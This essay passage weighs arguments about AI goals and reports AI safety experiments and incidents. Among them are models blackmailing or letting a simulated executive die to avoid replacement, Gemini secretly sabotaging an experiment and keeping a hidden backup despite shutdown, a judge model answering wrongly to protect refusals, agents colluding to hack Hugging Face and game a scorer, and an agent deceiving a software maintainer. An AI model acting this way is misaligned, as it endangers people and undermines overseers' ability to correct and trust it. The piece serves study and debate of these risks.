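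In his own open letter, Alexander answers that his argument needs only the obvious fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the differences between AI models' scores on a wide range of tests. Models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make better political forecasts, often without special training in either. He compares Pinker's objection to a spoof paper which argued that no machine could be larger than a human because things can be large in many ways, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person. He also recalls that when critics pointed out in 2022 that GPT-3 couldn't add one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but larger models did overcome them.

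Alexander makes the stronger case about ability, but his examples bear less directly on goals. He says that the models which score best also have more agency and can work on longer tasks, which makes a goal-directed AI easier to imagine. However, the ability to work for a month doesn't give an AI a goal that lasts for a thousand years. Pinker's remark about experiments still matters for how quickly an AI could become powerful, since some experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter is.

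An older complaint of Pinker's may be harder to answer. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he says that people who worry about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". A long chain of assumptions can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. If an AI's goal had an 80% chance of having each of the four features, and the chances were independent, it would have all four only 41% of the time. For the chance of all four to exceed 90%, each would need a probability of more than 97%.

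The calculation probably makes the argument look weaker than it is, because the features are unlikely to be independent. Training an AI to finish very long projects might make its goals both more stable and more far-reaching. An AI that lacked one of the features could also still be dangerous, as the coffee robot shows. But the calculation shows why someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

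### Does an AI have to want anything?

Pinker's remark about lust also raises the question of whether a machine without feelings can want anything. Yudkowsky and Soares ask in their book whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and reply that this is "between you and your dictionary", meaning that it will beat you whichever word you choose. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether an AI becomes conscious affects what we should predict it will do, and that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if machines will become conscious.

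Consciousness could change the prediction. A robot that dreaded being switched off would want to survive for its own sake, so it would still have a reason to resist shutdown after delivering the coffee. It would be more like the frightened child than the calm parent. A machine that never felt anything would not have this particular reason to resist.

The instrumental reason would remain even if the machine felt nothing, because it depends on what the machine's choices steer towards. As Clark puts it, instrumental convergence requires only "competence aimed at a goal". Stockfish feels no fear, but it protects its queen because losing the queen usually means losing the game. A stronger objection would be that only a conscious being could plan across the whole world as Stockfish plans across a board. But that is a claim about what unconscious machines can do, and it would become less believable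 each time one of them managed a longer and more varied task.

Asking an AI about its goals doesn't settle whether it has any. When Clark talked with ChatGPT about whether AI might take over, he noticed that it kept ending its answers with a teaser for the next topic. He asked why it wanted to talk. It replied that "want" was a figure of speech, but that there was "optimization pressure" behind its conversational tactics. ChatGPT learned to talk about itself from human writing and its makers' corrections, so its answer is weak evidence about what, if anything, goes on inside it. The teasers could keep Clark in the conversation whether or not ChatGPT wanted anything.

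## What have AI systems done when people stood in their way?

An AI's statements about its goals may be unreliable, but researchers can test what it does when someone is about to stop it. *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, did this in simulations. In one of them, a man plans to replace an AI, and the AI can let him die. This is about as close as an experiment has come to the scene in the bedroom.

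### The executive in the server room

In the simulation, the AI works for a fictional company, where it checks emergency alerts and cancels any that don't matter. An executive called Kyle, who is about to replace the AI, gets stuck in a server room that is running out of oxygen. This triggers an automatic call for help, which the AI can cancel. The models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, according to Lawfare. DeepSeek-R1 did so 94% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that never did.

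In a less extreme experiment, the AI learned from company emails that it was about to be replaced by another system, and that the person responsible for this was having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in such scenarios. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 did so only 12% of the time, according to Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie*.

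Kyle is a threat to the AI, and not just an obstacle, because he can end its work altogether. But the researchers had left the models almost no other way to stop him. If a survey asked parents to choose between hitting a spider with a shoe and leaving it on their child's pillow, most would probably choose the shoe, but the survey wouldn't show how many would rather have caught it in a glass. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and called the scenario with the trapped executive "extremely contrived". The 60% result shows that many models of the time would sacrifice a person in a story when nothing else would save their position, but it isn't an estimate of how often a real AI would let someone die.

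It is less clear whether the models were pursuing their own goals or ones they had been given. In the scenario with Kyle, the researchers had given the AI a goal that conflicted with his plans. In one version of the blackmail experiment, they gave it no particular goal and said that its replacement would have the same priorities, but most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others immediately cited the importance of self-preservation. The researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

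### Newer models on the same test

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. That result doesn't cover the case of the trapped executive.

In a longer account with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail to a gap in training. Anthropic had taught its earlier models to behave well almost entirely through conversations rather than tasks in which they could act. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, a model treats its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in stories do, which it has probably learned from science fiction. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

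The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Its rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the size of this set cut the rate to about 1%. The researchers matched that result by training the model to advise *people* who faced ethical dilemmas, using about a twenty-eighth as much text. Modest changes in training therefore removed most of the blackmail, which suggests that it wasn't an inevitable result of being intelligent and having a goal.

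There are reasons to doubt the perfect scores. Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios much like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in less familiar situations. Models may also recognise a famous test. *Agentic Misalignment*'s lead author and others report in a follow-up study that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs that it knew it was being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate spying scenario with models from several companies. It likewise found mostly refusals and called for harder, less widely known scenarios.

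### Acting on values nobody asked for

The follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), looked for new failures in 2026 models. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works on an experiment after its team leader has overruled its objection that the experiment would take away another model's ability to withdraw consent to training. Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most of the eleven other models sometimes interfered openly, but only one interfered secretly, and only once.

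In another experiment, researchers asked models to judge whether a second AI had obeyed its instructions. The second AI had always refused, because the instructions involved mass surveillance or causing distress to AI systems, so the correct answer was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74% of the time when researchers said that the correct answer would help train such refusals out of future models, but only 3% of the time when they said that the wrong answer would do so. The transcripts were the same, so the model's expectations about the consequences must have changed its answers.

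These goals seem to have come from training, since nobody had given them to the models for the task. Some are goals that many people would share. The people in these simulations were obstacles, and the models mostly worked around them without hurting anyone. But an AI that deceives its team for a good cause could also do so for a bad one, and the team could not easily tell the difference.

Researchers at the University of California found that AI models sometimes act to protect one another from shutdown. The models did so more often when they knew that other models were present, Fortune (2026) reports. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how people protect others in the texts they were trained on.

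In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When its operator told it to close down its work, it first reasoned that it needed to back itself up. It made a public copy, and after the operator told it to delete that copy, it kept a secret one. It treated the shutdown as a danger but did not attack the operator.

Lynch and colleagues set out to find failures and often adjusted their scenarios for particular models. They warn against using their figures to rank models. In 12 of 20 runs of the simulation about the experiment, Gemini's output also included a remark that the model might be in a test.

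### Does a model that resists shutdown want to survive?

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and carried on 88 to 95% of the time.

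An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 needed much stronger wording.

| What Palisade told Grok 4 | How often it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 88–95% (range for the three models) |
| Comply with a shutdown request | 72% |
| Comply even if this interrupts the task | 67% |
| Complying takes priority over literally any other instruction | 2% |

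Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models might be confused about what people wanted. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it often took the shutdown notice to be part of the puzzle. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the researchers also explained how to let the shutdown happen. The models also complied when the researchers told them that the shutdown would erase them and make way for a more capable system, although nearly the same news led other models to blackmail an executive.

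Rajamanoharan and Nanda also asked the models to shut down only *after* finishing the problems, and the models always did. A machine that wanted to survive for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist then, while one that wanted to finish its task would have had no reason to. A member of Palisade's team has since agreed that the models were largely trying to complete the task, and says the team never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive.

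This fits the prediction that AIs will protect themselves as a means to other goals. The models' goal was to solve the maths problems, and they avoided shutdown because it would have kept them from finishing. To the extent that they interpreted the notice as a real order, they treated the person who gave it as a threat to the task. But they allowed the shutdown when clearly instructed to, so their tendency to follow instructions was stronger than their tendency to finish the task.

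Thorstad thinks the tests are weak evidence that an AI would resist shutdown to carry on with something catastrophic. None of the models would have caused serious harm by continuing. The tests came from one study of one task, and when models were instructed to comply, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He accepts that some future models will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless people act to prevent it.

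The success of clear instructions is reassuring if people can foresee what to forbid. People can easily think to tell an AI to allow a shutdown, but they will find it harder to anticipate every shortcut that might help with a difficult task. In July 2026, two organisations discovered shortcuts they had not expected.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident, based on six days of work at OpenAI on behalf of METR.

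In a summary of their report, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately helped one another cheat between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

The investigators searched the agents' reasoning for motives. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. These agents had already found a way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. Others hoped to find the answers to particular tasks or wanted access to more computer systems.

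Hugging Face's staff hardly appear in this account, and not as a threat to remove or even as an obstacle. The company held something useful, so the attack is closest to the third reason for harm, taking resources. The scorer was more like a threat, since the agents believed it could disqualify them, but it was a program. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

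Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the others, so not all of them behaved as if they wanted to survive. Bostrom had allowed for this when he wrote that an agent has less reason to preserve itself if a copy can do its work.

Whether the agents were pursuing their own goal depends on how we describe it. OpenAI set the tasks and wanted real solutions, but the agents pursued a passing score. The system that turned over a Lego brick because its reward depended on the brick's height went wrong in the same way, but it didn't attack another company. At least one of OpenAI's agents recognised the others' actions as malicious and refused to take part.

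### The maintainer who refused

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

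In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project to help it complete the exercise. It deceived and pressured the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real harm, but it says that several came close.

The maintainer was an obstacle to the agent because they could reject the code, but they posed no danger to it. AISI set the goal, and it attributes the behaviour to the agent's persistence in pursuing that goal. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but nobody had told it not to either, because AISI hadn't thought such an instruction necessary for models with this kind of training.

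AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models the public uses do not run under these conditions. AISI also isn't sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the scenario was fictional.

Lynch and colleagues recall an earlier case from ordinary use. A software maintainer rejected a change proposed by another AI agent, MJ Rathbun, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. He too was an obstacle, and the agent tried to change his mind rather than get rid of him.

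The earlier rule for takeovers, that an attempt is worthwhile if *q* > *v*, helps explain why an agent would do so much for the sake of an exercise. An agent that believes it can't complete its task by permitted means expects almost nothing from obeying the rules, so *v* is close to zero. If it gives no weight to the harm it does, even a small chance of success (*q*) is enough to make breaking them worthwhile. So even the robot that had five minutes to fetch one cup of coffee might be less safe if the coffee machine were broken.

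In both July cases, some agents believed that their task was impossible by legitimate means. The agent that started the messages at OpenAI had concluded this, and in some of AISI's runs a mistake in the instructions implied it. But this belief doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to complete the exercise properly.

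### Are researchers reading too much into it?

Some critics think reports of dangerous AI behaviour mostly reflect what researchers told the AI to do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, gives the example of a chatbot that copied itself to another server to escape replacement. Hinton had told the story in a lecture as evidence that such systems really don't want people to shut them down. The essay points out that the researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy and that nothing else mattered, then given it an email saying its replacement would abandon that aim.

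Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve what people ask of it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, answered in the same essay that people don't behave like this. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't start collecting all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them.

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo thinks a machine could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which would fall apart unless it kept itself going. On this view, survival can't be just a subgoal, because a creature that really cared about surviving would put its own existence before any task it was given.

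Di Paolo may be right about caring, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on it. Palisade's models kept themselves running to finish some maths problems, and they stopped doing so when the instructions were clear enough. We would expect this behaviour if staying on were a subgoal, which doesn't require a body. Mitchell's example is stronger, because people have many other values that hold them back. The experiments are meant to test whether AIs have enough of these values.

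The essay's point about instructions is fair for much of the evidence from before 2026. It applies less well to the events of July, when nobody had told the agents to attack a company or deceive a maintainer. Companies will also keep giving AI systems goals, so knowing that a harmful system got its goal from a person would be little reassurance. Mitchell herself says that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were "just role-playing".

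A more detailed criticism came from AISI itself, a year before its own incident. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and caused a sensation by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

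Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers have repeated several of these mistakes. The researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often with nothing to compare them with. They rarely say in advance what would count as scheming, and they describe models as "willing" or "pretending" when a simpler explanation would do. For example, a model ordered both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may waver between the two orders. Nobody would call it a danger to humanity if it wavered between recommending two desserts. Summerfield and colleagues also say that the blackmail scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and encouraged it to use blackmail.

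They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly and still be unlikely to hurt anyone after the show. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail as the model continuing a dramatic story, which supports this comparison. But an actor knows when the play is over and has a life outside it. An AI agent with access to real systems might not be able to tell a play from real life, and AISI can't say whether Mythos 5 could.

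Some later research has addressed the criticism about comparisons. Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the instructions to find out why models resisted shutdown, and found a less alarming explanation than the original result suggested. Lynch and colleagues changed only the stated consequences of a judgement and found that models gave wrong answers to protect behaviour they approved of, which is more alarming. Summerfield and colleagues had wanted evidence good enough to settle whether AI can scheme, a possibility they never ruled out, and the better evidence since then has been mixed.

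### From current systems to a superintelligence

These cases show that an AI can act against people without human emotions, as the calm parent in the comparison does against the spider. To complete an exercise, Mythos 5 pressured a stranger, and AISI could explain this without supposing that it was angry or afraid. This counts against the view of Cashmore and others that people expect AI to turn on them only because they imagine it with human emotions. The cases also show that a modest task can be enough to lead an AI to act against people, at least when it expects to fail by permitted means.

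These experiments can't show how a superintelligence would regard people, because every AI in them was in a much weaker position than a superintelligence would be. Kyle could replace the AI, and OpenAI and AISI could and did stop their agents. The experiments are more informative about the period before an AI's position is secure, when Christiano and others expect it to have most reason to see people as a threat. But the only case here in which an AI let someone die was in a simulation that gave it almost no alternative.

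Good behaviour in tests becomes harder to interpret as models become more capable. A superintelligence would presumably recognise a test more easily than Sonnet 4.5 does, and if it had something to hide, it would behave well until the test was over. Bad behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret, because a model that thinks it is in a story may do things it wouldn't do to real people. Gemini often suspected it was being tested in the simulation where it hid its sabotage.

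Making the scenarios more realistic only partly solves this problem, since a more capable model will notice smaller flaws. Suppressing a model's internal signs of suspicion, as the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 did, is more promising because it doesn't depend on fooling the model. But researchers have to find those signs first, and nobody knows whether they could find them in a superintelligence.
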